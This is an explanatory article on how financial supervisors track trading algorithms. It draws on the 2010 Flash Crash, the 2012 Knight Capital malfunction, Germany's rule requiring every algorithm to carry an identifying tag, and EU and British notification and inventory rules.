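# Can regulators see which automated systems are running critical infrastructure?

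## What supervisors need to know, and why finance tried first

Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as electricity, water, transport, telecommunications and finance. Supervisors are the public bodies that oversee the firms in these sectors. Automated systems now make many of the decisions that supervisors once asked people to explain, and supervisors can see much more of those systems in some sectors than in others. Efforts to track them have gone furthest in finance, where since about 2010 authorities in several countries have assigned identification numbers to the programs that trade shares, required firms to declare that they use them, and collected billions of order records.

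An automated system is a program or machine that decides or acts without a person approving each step. An AI system is an automated system whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data, so even its makers cannot predict everything it will do by reading the code. The trading programs that first alarmed supervisors, in 2010 and 2012, were an older kind of automated system that followed rules written by programmers. A deployment is one system used by one organisation for one purpose. If two water companies run the same forecasting model, that is one model and two deployments, and a supervisor who knows only about the model does not know which companies' pumps depend on it.

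Financial markets are critical infrastructure, even though a fault at a stock exchange doesn't cut off the power. Companies raise money in these markets, households keep their savings there, and trouble at one firm reaches others within seconds. In *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, Mary Schapiro (2010), then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), recalled that Congress had recognised the securities markets as "an important national asset" when it ordered the SEC in 1975 to link them into a national system.

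### Five questions

A supervisor has visibility of automation to the extent that it can answer five questions:

1. Use: which organisations use automated systems, and for what?
2. Identity: when something happens, which system did it?
3. Behaviour: what did the system do, step by step?
4. Condition: is the system working properly?
5. Dependence: what does the system rely on, and who else relies on the same thing?

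Answering one of these questions rarely answers another. A firm that tells its supervisor it trades by algorithm has answered only the question of use. A perfect log of orders answers the question of behaviour but may not show which program sent them. Condition is probably the hardest to judge from outside, because a broken program can send orders that look entirely normal individually. Supervisors also need answers quickly if they are to stop an accident, although one that arrives after five months can still help them write a rule.

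### Orders, exchanges, brokers and algorithms

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of something, usually with a condition on the price. A limit order sets the worst price the investor will accept. A market order trades at the best price available, with no such limit. A stop-loss order becomes a market order to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Most investors pass their orders to a broker, a firm with access to the market, and the broker sends them to an exchange. The exchange keeps a list of waiting orders, called the order book, and matches buyers with sellers. In the United States, many exchanges compete to trade the same shares, so a single stock has several order books.

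American exchanges also do some of the policing. Each is a "self-regulatory organisation" and must make its members comply with securities law, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). FINRA, the industry body for brokers, has the same duty. The SEC supervises them all, while the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to settle a trade at a later date.

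A trading algorithm is a program that places orders. According to the CFTC, its strategy sets details such as the time, price and quantity of each order in advance. Coombs (2016), in *What is an algorithm?*, an interview study of how regulators tried to define algorithms, gives a very simple example: if asset X is available at a specified price, then buy. High-frequency trading runs such instructions thousands of times a second, with no person involved. By September 2010, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Chief Schapiro Talks About Market Structure, 'Flash Crash'* (2010), high-frequency firms accounted for more than half of US share trading by volume, and many sent 90 or more orders for every trade they completed. Schapiro added that some of the most active firms were not registered as broker-dealers. The SEC therefore had an incomplete view even of which firms were using trading algorithms.

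Still, finance was an easier place to start than water supply. A trading algorithm can't do anything without sending a message to an exchange, which has its own reasons to keep a record of it, whereas a command that opens a valve doesn't have to leave the site. Financial supervisors also already had licensed brokers and exchanges they could make demands of. Coombs calls Germany's rule on numbering algorithms the first attempt at surveillance of algorithms "in any walk of economic life". Two accidents in the American stock market led to such rules, and the first gave its name to a whole class of events.

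### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices had drifted down all day on worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already held. The E-mini is a future whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's algorithm aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time, so it sold faster as trading increased. This account comes from the CFTC and SEC's joint report of 30 September 2010, which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length.

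High-frequency traders, arbitrageurs and other buyers took the first contracts. The arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought E-minis while selling shares or index funds, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. By 2:45:28, the E-mini's order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then halted trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

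Share prices swung more than futures prices. According to Schapiro, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of American shares, lost 573 points in five minutes and stood 9.16 percent below the previous day's close at 2:47, then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. Some shares kept falling after futures had started to recover. Stop-loss orders became market orders, and where no genuine buyers remained, market orders were executed at "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as a penny that nobody expected to honour. One stock opened above $40, traded at a penny and closed above $40. In twenty minutes investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices 60 percent or more away from those of 2:40. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

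Regulators took far longer to explain those minutes. On 11 May Schapiro told Congress that the SEC could not point to a single cause, and that its staff were sifting more than 17 million trades from one hour. A week later the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) listed six lines of inquiry, and the agencies' staff could not yet completely rule out a typing error or a hacker. They wrote that trading happened in microseconds, but the process for collecting data about it was "neither standardized nor fully automated".

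The futures side of the inquiry moved fairly quickly. The E-mini trades on only one platform, and the records the CFTC receives include an identifier for every account. Within twelve days the staff had described a trader who only sold, was active from about 2:32 to 2:51, and accounted for about 9 percent of the volume. By early July they had a second-by-second analysis of the whole order book.

For shares, the SEC had nothing comparable. To find out whether buyers had vanished, its staff needed the order books of thousands of stocks across many exchanges. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) reports that when they tried to assemble these from the separate records of exchanges and FINRA, they could not reliably remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence. They instead combined four data sets, totaling more than 5.3 billion records, from exchanges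 that could supply order books. The work took nearly five months, and the data covered an estimated 90 percent of the day's orders and trades.

The exchanges' records also did not identify the customer behind an order, or even show whether two sets of orders came from the same customer. Brokers could supply customer names on request through "blue sheets", but these listed only completed trades, not orders, and omitted the time of execution.

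In the stock market, the questions of behaviour, identity and dependence all went unanswered for months. The agencies needed both order books to establish that buying interest had drained from the futures before it drained from the shares. As for condition, the selling algorithm seems to have done just what its users had set it to do, and a report on its health that afternoon would have raised no alarm. But the health of one exchange was disputed. Shortly before the steepest fall, two other exchanges stopped routing orders to NYSE Arca under a rule for venues that respond too slowly. NYSE Arca denied having any problem that justified this, and the SEC had to investigate who was right.

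Better records would not have ended every argument. Kirilenko and colleagues had account-level data on every E-mini trade and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. Coombs, drawing on the official report, says their algorithms withdrew en masse. The two descriptions partly concern different markets, since the first covers only futures. But Kirilenko and colleagues also had to infer which accounts belonged to high-frequency traders from how much each one traded and how quickly its holdings returned to their usual level. They note that analysts still disagreed about how the big seller had placed its orders. The data firm Nanex argued that none were of the kind that executes at once, while a later academic study put the share of market orders at half.

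The public did not get to see everything that supervisors saw. The final report described the trader only as a large fundamental investor. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) recounted that press reports widely took this to be Waddell & Reed, a firm in Kansas. US law generally forbids the CFTC to disclose such details about individual traders.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

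Identifying the firm responsible for the second accident, Knight Capital, took less than five months. Knight was a registered broker-dealer whose trading, for itself and its customers, made up about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its main systems was a router, SMARS, which split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent these out until it had filled the parent. The facts come from the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

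The router still held the code for a function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when a parent order was filled, and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight meant to delete the old code at the same time, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

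When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it had lost its counter. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. While looking for the fault on the live system, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg there too. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by over 10 percent, and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

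Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of Knight's staff, each identifying the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Senior people did see a huge position building up in one account at the open. The account had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. After a smaller accident the previous October, in which a trading desk quoted prices from leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, Knight had repaired that one system without looking for problems elsewhere.

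No report to a supervisor could have described the system's condition correctly, because no one at Knight realised that the eighth server still held the old code. Identity was unclear even inside the firm. The account collected positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. There was also a hidden dependence, since Knight had moved the counter in 2005 so that another application could use it. The system's behaviour was visible enough for the SEC to count the trades afterwards. By coincidence, the SEC's rule for the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of orders across all American stock exchanges, appeared in the official gazette on the day of the accident. Such a record would have captured all of Knight's orders but no information about the server that produced them.

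Knight had a partial list of its systems. Since July 2011 an SEC rule had required brokers to keep a written description of the controls on their market access, in part to help examiners. Knight's compliance department drafted one that September, but it left out the Electronic Trading Group, a significant source of the firm's orders. Another desk, which had made erroneous trades in the preceding months, was missing until July 2012. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, although the rule required certification that its controls did comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under that rule. Staff had reviewed the controls periodically, but each time they first had to spend considerable effort finding out what the description omitted. In these reviews they never considered what would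 happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

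## Germany's rule that every trading algorithm carry a number

On the morning of its accident, Knight's staff could not tell which of their own programs was buying shares. Surveillance officers at German exchanges faced a milder version of this problem every working day, because they could see which firm and trader had sent an order but not which of the trader's programs had produced it. Under Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act of 2013, every order that an algorithm sends to a German exchange has had to carry a number identifying that algorithm since 1 April 2014. The same applies to every later change or cancellation.

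The Act as a whole came about more because of politics than because of any accident in Germany. Officials and industry people told Coombs that it was a response to the failure of Angela Merkel's coalition to introduce a financial transaction tax. The tagging rule came from the surveillance department at Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt Stock Exchange and the derivatives exchange Eurex. The department saw the bill as a chance to get a tool it wanted, and it had a direct channel to the people drafting the Act because both exchanges fall under German administrative law.

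### What surveillance officers could not see

The officers complained less about speed than about the difficulty of working out what had caused what. A senior officer told Coombs that their software could already replay any stretch of trading forwards, backwards or in slow motion. But in "momentum ignition", for example, a firm sends orders meant to set off a rapid price movement. To prove it, an officer has to show that this firm's orders, and nobody else's, started the movement.

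A financial technologist told Coombs that a single trader may send a thousand orders from six strategies at once, and that 99 percent of a cheating trader's business is usually legitimate. If all the orders carry the same trader's ID, the few suspicious ones are hidden among the rest. Orders from unrelated strategies can also happen to form a pattern that resembles manipulation. A manager at Eurex and another at Deutsche Börse wrote in FIA's *Regulating automated trading* (2014) that several clients could also trade under one member's exchange code.

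Asking the firm did not always help. According to Eurex's *Algo Flagging* (2014), a guide for the exchange's members, knowledge of a strategy was often spread across a firm's staff, so officers had no single person to call. Firms were also reluctant to explain their strategies, even to regulators. Nobody could reproduce a decision if the firm had not kept the inputs, and it might not have.

The officers could have asked to read the programs instead. Industry groups had feared this since 2010, when the European Commission suggested that firms should explain the design, purpose and functioning of their algorithms to supervisors. They warned that trade secrets would leak, and one doubted that supervisors had the staff to review what they received. German officials objected that a manipulator was unlikely to hand over the incriminating part of the code, and that firms changed their algorithms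 every few weeks on average, too often for even a large team of analysts to keep up.

With tags, an officer who sees something odd can ask what algorithm number 5 was doing and how it relates to number 4, without asking the firm to account for a whole morning's trading. BaFin, the federal financial supervisor, sets out the powers behind such questions in its *Translation of the main provisions of the High Frequency Trading Act* (2014). The state authority that supervises an exchange may at any time demand a description of a firm's algorithmic strategies, with their parameters and limits, and may prohibit a strategy. An exchange's disciplinary committee can fine a member up to €250,000 for breaking the exchange's rules, or ban it for up to 30 trading days.

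### One number for each decision path

Before officials could number algorithms, they had to decide where one ended and the next began. They consulted the industry for twelve months. Some firms said every if-then instruction was an algorithm, others said a whole strategy was, and the rest proposed definitions in between. Officials would have had to read code again if they numbered each instruction, but numbering whole strategies would have let a firm put whatever it liked under one label.

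The supervisory authority of the state of Hesse, which oversees both Frankfurt exchanges, defined "trading algorithm" in guidelines of late 2013. The definition rests on an order's seven parameters: the instrument, whether to buy or sell, the size, the order type, the price limit, the trading venue and the time of sending. A trading algorithm is the entire sequence of calculation steps, called the decision path, that sets or changes any of these parameters, or deletes the order, without human intervention. If a trader chooses the share and whether to buy or sell it, and a program chooses the size and the time of sending, only the program's part needs a tag. That part gets a single tag even if the firm thinks of it as three algorithms working together.

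Eurex gave its members worked cases, among them these:

| What the firm runs | Tags needed |
|---|---|
| A product that can either spread an order evenly over time or match it to trading volume | Two |
| A program that takes prices from a share's home market when that is open, and from futures when it is closed | Two |
| A program that uses the value of an index, and switches to another data supplier | One |
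| A program that trades on news, and waits ten seconds before acting on some sources | Two |
| One system for both market making (quoting prices to buy and sell) and statistical arbitrage | At least two |
| A safeguard that deletes all of a client's orders when the connection fails | None |

Changing the data supplier makes no difference because the program does the same thing with the price, whoever sends it. A program that receives the source along with the price has two paths if it calculates differently depending on the source, and one if it ignores the source.

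An order router that decides the timing, size and price of each piece of an order also counts as an algorithm, so Knight's router would probably have needed a tag in Frankfurt. When a broker passes on a client's order unchanged, the client's tag has to reach the exchange. But if the broker's own router changes any of the seven parameters, the broker needs to send only its own tag. The client's algorithm can then be missing from the record, so the officer sees only the last program in the chain and has to ask about the one before it.

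An algorithm must keep the same tag until it changes materially, and then it needs a new one. Under the guidelines, a change is material if it alters the instructions and makes the algorithm behave differently. For example, an algorithm needs a new tag if two steps are reversed so that it chooses the venue before the volume. The officials let firms judge which changes to numerical settings were material. One official told Coombs that nobody cared whether a parameter was 1.0 or 1.2, and that large firms normally knew when a change was material because they had to hedge something else.

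Parsons's trade press article *Algo flagging looms large in Germany* quoted a market commentator named Lisy, who took the opposite view, that seemingly minor changes to an algorithm's inputs could dramatically alter how it placed orders. Both men are probably right about some algorithms, which is why nobody has found a good threshold for a rule. The definition also suits programs whose behaviour follows from written instructions. A model that retrained on each day's prices might keep the same code but behave differently each day, and the guidelines do not make clear whether it would need a new tag every time or could keep the same one.

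### How one strategy becomes dozens of tags

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A firm runs what its traders regard as a single arbitrage algorithm. The program has a separate routine for each of three venues and four different rules for setting the volume. It sometimes fixes the venue first and sometimes the volume. Finally, one of two routines chooses the type of order. The number of decision paths is

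3 venues × 4 volume rules × 2 sequences × 2 order-type routines = 48.

The firm has one algorithm by its own count and 48 under the German rule. If it makes a material change to one of its four volume rules, it has to replace 12 tags, because a quarter of the paths run through that volume rule. One such change every four weeks would require 156 new tags in a year, even if the firm added no strategies.

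Real programs can have many more branches. A senior surveillance officer told Coombs that a firm might have one arbitrage algorithm by its own definition but have to mark 5,000 different paths through it. The invented firm would have 4,800 paths if its program had two more stages with ten alternatives each. The order of the steps matters as much as their number. One of Eurex's diagrams shows a program with five instructions that always starts with the same one and then runs any two of the other four, in either order, which gives 12 tags. If all five could run in any order, and the program could skip any of them, there would be 325 tags. With seven instructions there would be 13,699, though few programs allow every combination.

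Eurex suggested three ways to assign the numbers. A firm could string together the numbers of the instructions, so that tag 5341 meant instruction 5, then 3, 4 and 1. It could number every possible path through the instructions in advance. Or it could have the program record each path as it ran and give each new path a new number.

Whether numbers are assigned as the program runs or listed in advance could matter a great deal in an accident like Knight's. Numbers assigned as the program ran would probably have shown that orders were coming from an unfamiliar path when the old Power Peg code started running again. A list drawn up in advance would have included that path only if somebody at Knight had remembered that it existed.

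### How firms complied

Eurex provided a four-byte field, which can hold about 4.3 billion values, but keeping the numbers unique was difficult because many firms bought their software. Two vendors might both use the tag 123, one for an algorithm based on the clock and the other for an algorithm based on trading volume. Exchanges offered workarounds, such as putting a vendor code in front of the tag. In August 2014, four months after the rule took effect, Eurex was still sending members instructions on the subject in its circular *Kennzeichnung von Handelsalgorithmen im Rahmen des deutschen HFT-Gesetzes* (2014). Some older connections to the Frankfurt exchange could not carry a usable tag, as Deutsche Börse's *Flagging of Orders generated through algorithmic Trading* (2013) had warned, so members could not meet the rule through them.

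The rule covered every direct exchange member that used algorithms, but it was part of a law with "high-frequency trading" in its name. Sam Tyfield, a lawyer, told Parsons shortly before the deadline that many slower firms believed they were exempt.

Coombs has published the most detailed study of what happened next. In 2014 and 2015 he held fifteen interviews with twenty people, including a German regulator, a senior surveillance officer, European officials preparing a similar rule, and compliance officers, who make sure a firm follows the law. He did not get to speak to the front-line staff who used the tags day to day.

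Coombs found that firms were counting in quite different ways. One claimed to have issued four tags since it began to comply, while another was issuing thousands a year. Surveillance staff at Deutsche Börse confirmed that the numbers varied this much. Smaller firms complied in name only or not at all. They said they lacked the money and technical staff, and they doubted that surveillance officers could use the data. Somewhat larger firms decided that material changes were too rare to need a method for spotting them.

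Even sophisticated firms disagreed about how to decide whether a change to an algorithm was material. One gave each parameter a weight and used a formula, while another gave its programmers sheets of examples and relied on their judgement. When compliance officers from several firms met in London to compare their approaches, they had a big argument about what counted as a different strategy. One of them told Coombs that he changed any rule that was unclear or made no sense.

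Nobody can therefore add up the tags to find out how many algorithms are trading in Frankfurt, or compare two firms by their totals. A firm with 4,000 tags may run fewer strategies than one with four. Any authority that wants to count automated systems across firms will have the same problem unless it can define a unit that all firms apply in the same way.

The consultation also showed that only some of the largest European and American high-frequency firms could supply documents explaining how their algorithms worked, which worried officials more than the counting. By the officials' estimate, relayed in an interview, these firms made up 20 percent of the market before the rule took effect. The trading desks of banks often used programs from outside suppliers and said they did not know exactly how these worked. One official recalled people whose whole understanding of an algorithm was that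 they pushed a button. The Act responded by requiring firms to document every change to a trading algorithm.

### Whether the tags helped

Soon after tagging began, Karsten Hiestermann of the Hesse authority told a London conference that members had flagged between 90 and 95 percent of orders, according to Markets Media's *German Regulator Warns on Algo Tagging*. That share is high for a new rule, but it measures only how many orders carried a tag. The firm with four tags could have flagged every order and still told the officers almost nothing about which program was doing what. It is also unclear whether the remaining 5 to 10 percent came from firms that had failed to comply or from people trading by hand, who didn't have to tag their orders.

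Hiestermann also said that the authorities had underestimated the difficulties and that "the quality of surveillance suffered". The article suggests that the tags caused this. They may well have done so at first, because they produced a large amount of new and inconsistent data, which the surveillance unit had to buy new technology to analyse. But Hiestermann may have meant that automated trading in general had harmed surveillance, since Eurex's guide, published that March, had said this in almost the same words as a reason for introducing the tags. He added that the data did not replace judgement, and that it put the surveillance team "into a position where they can ask questions".

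Coombs's interviewees likewise said that tags let them see how one firm's algorithm reacted to another's, even when neither tag matched anything the firms would call an algorithm. In "layering", as he describes it, a firm offers shares at a price above the market, drives the price up with bids, and cancels the bids once it has sold. The pattern may be a coincidence if the bids and the sales carry the tags of two unrelated strategies, but if one tag appears on both, day after day, the officer has a good reason to call the firm. For this purpose it matters little whether the firm divides its programs into forty paths or four hundred, as long as it does so consistently and doesn't give everything the same number.

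Coombs acknowledges that the evidence for this is thin. The people who praised the tags had helped to create them, and he had no figures on cases brought against firms. The federal government told members of parliament in the Bundestag's *Hochfrequenzhandel in Deutschland* (2018) that it had never evaluated the Act, because European rules had by then replaced its provisions. BaFin had investigated possible manipulation by algorithm both before and after 2013 and had referred cases to prosecutors, but the government's answer does not connect any of them with a tag.

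According to the same answer, the tag data do not show which algorithms are high-frequency ones, so the government could not use them to work out whether high-frequency trading had grown since the High-Frequency Trading Act. For the Frankfurt exchange, it relied instead on a European study of a sample of stocks from May 2013, which estimated that high-frequency trading made up between 19 and 36 percent of trading, depending on the method.

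The data also stayed with the exchanges' surveillance offices and the state authorities that supervise them. BaFin does not supervise exchanges. Prices on the German market fell suddenly in February 2014, shortly before tagging began. Eurex's surveillance office investigated and informed BaFin, which made no inquiry of its own, according to the Bundestag's *Aufsicht über in Deutschland tätige Hochfrequenzhändler* (2014). By 2018, BaFin had never needed to use its own power to demand descriptions of trading strategies, because talking to firms had been enough.

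The rule had a clearer effect inside trading firms. Compliance officers told Coombs that traders used to brush them off, seeing no need to share details of their algorithms. The rule legally required traders to explain what they had changed. At one firm, compliance officers sat in the trading room, watched traders modify code, and made them justify any claim that a change was not material. The rule wasn't designed for this, but it addressed the ignorance that the consultation had uncovered. It might also have helped at Knight, where nobody checked the installation of new code.

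### The European identifiers

On 3 January 2018, MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, extended the flagging of trading algorithms to the rest of the European Union. BaFin's *Algorithmic trading and high-frequency trading* confirms that Germany kept its own flagging duty. Germany also adapted the duty, and exchange rules must now cover the people who initiate orders as well, according to the Bavarian Ministry of Economic Affairs (2018), which supervises the Munich exchange. Austrian law, in the text published by JUSLINE, also requires the exchange to make its members flag algorithmic orders and identify the different algorithms behind them.

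The European rules separate two decisions that the German decision path had combined. Under a European Commission regulation (2017), an investment-decision algorithm determines what to buy or sell, and an execution algorithm then generates the orders and sends them to one or more venues. Exchanges' order records and the transaction reports that firms send to supervisors have a field for each decision, and each field can hold the identifier of an algorithm or a person. *MiFID II / MiFIR Flagging Requirements*, a guide for users of trading software, explains how to fill in the fields. If a trader decides to buy a share and leaves the buying to a program, the investment field contains a code for the trader and the execution field contains the algorithm's ID. If a program makes both decisions, both fields contain an algorithm's ID.

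Numbering investment and execution algorithms separately makes it easier to find who or what was responsible for a trade. In principle, it should also limit the number of identifiers. A firm with 20 investment algorithms and 10 execution algorithms that work in any pairing has 200 possible combinations but needs only 30 identifiers. Completed transactions also carry the identifiers, so a supervisor can trace a suspicious trade to a program, whereas in 2010 the SEC could not trace trades even to customers.

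Exchanges also use the distinction for other purposes. Since April 2021, Eurex has required an additional ID on some orders for its self-match prevention function, which stops a firm's orders from trading against each other. The requirement applies only when a firm trades for itself and an algorithm makes both the investment and execution decisions.

Evidence on the quality of the identifiers is harder to find than the rules about them. A reporting handbook by Deutsche Börse Group (2023) describes regular error reports on "short codes", the numbers that stand in for longer identifiers such as a trader's national ID. The reports cover missing registrations, codes that are not unique and codes that are not consistent, and members can face sanctions for any of these. The exchange therefore expects such mistakes, but the existence of the reports does not show how common they are. An algorithm's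 ID is harder to verify than a trader's because no government office issues it, so the exchange can compare it only with what the firm has declared.

Some exchanges ask members to declare their algorithms. Tradegate Exchange's *Registration and Test of Trading Algorithms* shows that in 2017 the Berlin exchange asked its members for a table of all the algorithms they had tested and were already using, with columns for the member, the algorithm's ID, whether the member had tested it and whether it was in use. With such a table, an officer can at least notice an ID that nobody has declared. Since January 2026, the exchange's successor, Tradegate Berlin Stock Exchange, has required members to test each new algorithm in the exchange's own test environment before first using it.

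Years after the identifiers became compulsory, it is still unclear what counts as one algorithm. ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, has issued a briefing for national supervisors because their practices had diverged, and says there that what constitutes an algorithm needs clarifying.

### A simpler flag in American futures markets

American futures exchanges had avoided defining what counts as one algorithm. When Germany was preparing its tags, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange only required members to distinguish algorithmic orders from others, according to a contributor to Finextra's *Identity crisis for algos*. Under such a requirement, a firm doesn't have to decide whether it runs one algorithm with many settings or many algorithms, or whether a program becomes a different algorithm on a faster computer. The contributor thought the German rule left the last question open.

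The flag costs little to apply and, unlike German tags, can be compared between firms. Economists at the CFTC have used it to measure how much of the trading in different futures markets is automated. FinTech Futures' *Algo tagging*, a commentary critical of the German rule from the regulatory think tank JWG, accepted that knowing an order came from a machine could help explain unusual trading. It objected to tagging the whole decision path, which it compared to making racing drivers explain their decisions while driving. The comparison is a little unfair, because a tag is just a number and the firm explains the decision later, if an officer asks.

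A yes-or-no flag shows only whether an algorithm was used. A regulator can't use it to tell apart six strategies run by the same trader, or to distinguish a faulty program from those working properly. In the Flash Crash, the large seller of E-mini contracts and the high-frequency traders who bought the first of those contracts were all using programs, so the flag would have marked both sides of those trades as automated.

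## The European and British notification rules for algorithmic trading

Article 17 of the EU's MiFID II directive, which has applied since January 2018, requires a firm to tell its supervisors that it trades by algorithm, but not how many algorithms it has or what they do. This is less granular than the American flag, which is attached to every order that a program sends. Britain kept the EU rules after leaving. Supervisors may ask a firm that has notified them for much more information, so the value of the duty depends largely on whether they ask.

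### Who has to tell whom

MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". The definition excludes systems that only route orders to a trading venue or only process completed trades. It also excludes a program that alerts a trader to an opportunity, as long as the trader places the order by hand.

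A firm that trades by algorithm must notify the supervisor in its home country and the supervisor of each venue where it trades this way as a member. For example, an Irish firm that trades by algorithm as a member of exchanges in Paris and Madrid must notify the Irish, French and Spanish authorities. The home supervisor may demand a description of the firm's strategies, the limits on its systems, its main risk controls and details of its tests. It can ask for these regularly or when it sees a reason.

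The venue's supervisor has to get this information through the firm's home supervisor, which must pass it on without undue delay. This spares firms from answering the same questions in several countries. But if an Irish firm's algorithm disrupts trading in Madrid, the Spanish authority, which needs answers most urgently, has to rely on the Irish authority to question the firm.

High-frequency firms must also keep time-ordered records of all their orders, cancellations, trades and quotations, and hand them over on request. A supervisor that knows which firm to ask can therefore reconstruct what that firm did.

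RTS 6, a technical standard that the European Commission adopted in 2016, sets out what the firms themselves must do. A firm has to test its algorithms away from the live market before first use and after any material change. It must show that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. Every order has to pass checks on price, value and volume before it leaves the firm. While the algorithms run, the trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor them. The firm also needs a "kill functionality" to cancel its outstanding orders in an emergency.

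Once a year the firm assesses its own compliance with these requirements and writes a validation report, which senior management must approve. It has to send the report to its supervisor only if the supervisor asks. The rules rely heavily on firms because supervisors lack the resources to scrutinise firms' trading systems fully, according to *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II*, an interview study of the British market.

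### What the notifications showed

The EU's markets authority, ESMA, reported in its *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021) that supervisors in 18 countries had received 246 notifications as home supervisors and 911 as supervisors of trading venues. ESMA inferred that the average firm traded by algorithm on roughly four venues. This estimate is rough because some of the 911 may have come from firms based outside the 18 countries. The report's national figures for venues also add up to 872, not 911.

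Some national supervisors would often need another authority's help. Belgium had received 58 notifications as a venue supervisor but only two as a home supervisor, so it would have had to go through another country's authority to question nearly all of those firms. The corresponding counts were 43 and two for Finland, and 42 and two for Portugal.

ESMA warned that the counts might not include every firm that traded by algorithm. For example, exchange members that do not need an investment firm licence must also notify, but very few had. On the largest venues, 42 to 60 percent of members had typically notified, compared with fewer than 10 percent on some regional exchanges. ESMA found no simple link between a venue's size and the share of its members that had notified. A low share could mean that members traded by hand or that they had failed to notify, and regulators cannot tell which from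 the notifications alone.

The notifications also don't show how much trading the algorithms do. ESMA had to collect those figures separately from 52 trading venues. In that data, high-frequency trading made up about 60 percent of share trading by volume in 2018 and 2019. Almost no bond trading was algorithmic until 2019, when the algorithmic share jumped, reaching about 80 percent in the third quarter. A firm that had already notified its supervisor of its share-trading algorithms could have contributed to that jump without changing the number of notifications.

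The directive also set no deadline for notifications, and each national authority had its own procedure. FIA's *MiFID II*, a guide for the futures industry, lists the procedures of 17 authorities. ESMA proposed a common template, which most firms welcomed, and wanted the law to require notification "without undue delay".

Supervisors knew even less about clients who traded through another firm's connection. Under "direct electronic access", an exchange member lets a client send orders to the exchange under the member's trading code. In the 18 countries, home supervisors had received 87 notifications from firms offering such access, but no EU rule required these firms to say how many clients used it. A client may also pass the access on to its own clients. The member must be able to tell those clients' orders apart, but RTS 6 doesn't require it to know who the clients are.

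ESMA proposed that members should submit a list of all these users, including the clients' clients, and update it every year. Most of the firms that commented objected that the list would be a burden and that reports of completed trades already identified the users. ESMA replied that the reports did not always identify them, for example where the user did not own the securities it was trading.

The rules did not cover trading outside exchanges and other venues. Some large dealers, known as systematic internalisers, quote prices and fill clients' orders from their own account. ESMA wanted those that used algorithms to notify their supervisors and have some of the same safeguards, including a kill functionality. Many dealers answered that a faulty quote would harm only the dealer that issued it. ESMA thought it could also confuse other traders and set off a chain reaction.

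### Why ESMA did not grade algorithms

A notification does not distinguish between a program that splits an order into equal parts and one that decides by itself what to buy. Several firms asked ESMA to separate simple algorithms from complex ones. Some wanted different treatment for programs that only execute orders, and others wanted to exclude market making.

ESMA considered lighter rules for simple algorithms and decided against them. The law would have had to define a complex algorithm, which ESMA called "particularly tricky" when the technology was changing so quickly. National supervisors might also have distinguished simple from complex algorithms differently, although MiFID II was meant to make their practices more alike. Most of the firms that commented did not want separate requirements either.

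Germany's experience with tags supports ESMA here, since firms there could not even agree on what counted as one algorithm. Another reason to be wary of grading by complexity is that a simple program can do as much harm as a complex one if someone gives it the wrong order, as Citigroup showed seven months after ESMA's report.

At least two of ESMA's proposals had still not taken effect in early 2026. ESMA had suggested requiring firms to submit a self-assessment every two years in place of the yearly one, but its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) still describes a yearly exercise. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's commentary, treats the rules as still confined to orders for trading venues, so the extension to dealers had not happened. The proposal that exchange members list their clients with direct access had probably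 not taken effect either, since ESMA's briefing describes members' duties for these clients at length without mentioning such a list.

### Britain's inventories

British regulators go beyond notification and expect firms to keep inventories of their algorithms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in financial markets, published guidance in 2018 that encourages firms to list their algorithms and the risk controls on each. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, set out a similar expectation that year. The inventory stays with the firm, like a bank's inventory of its models, and supervisors see it when they ask.

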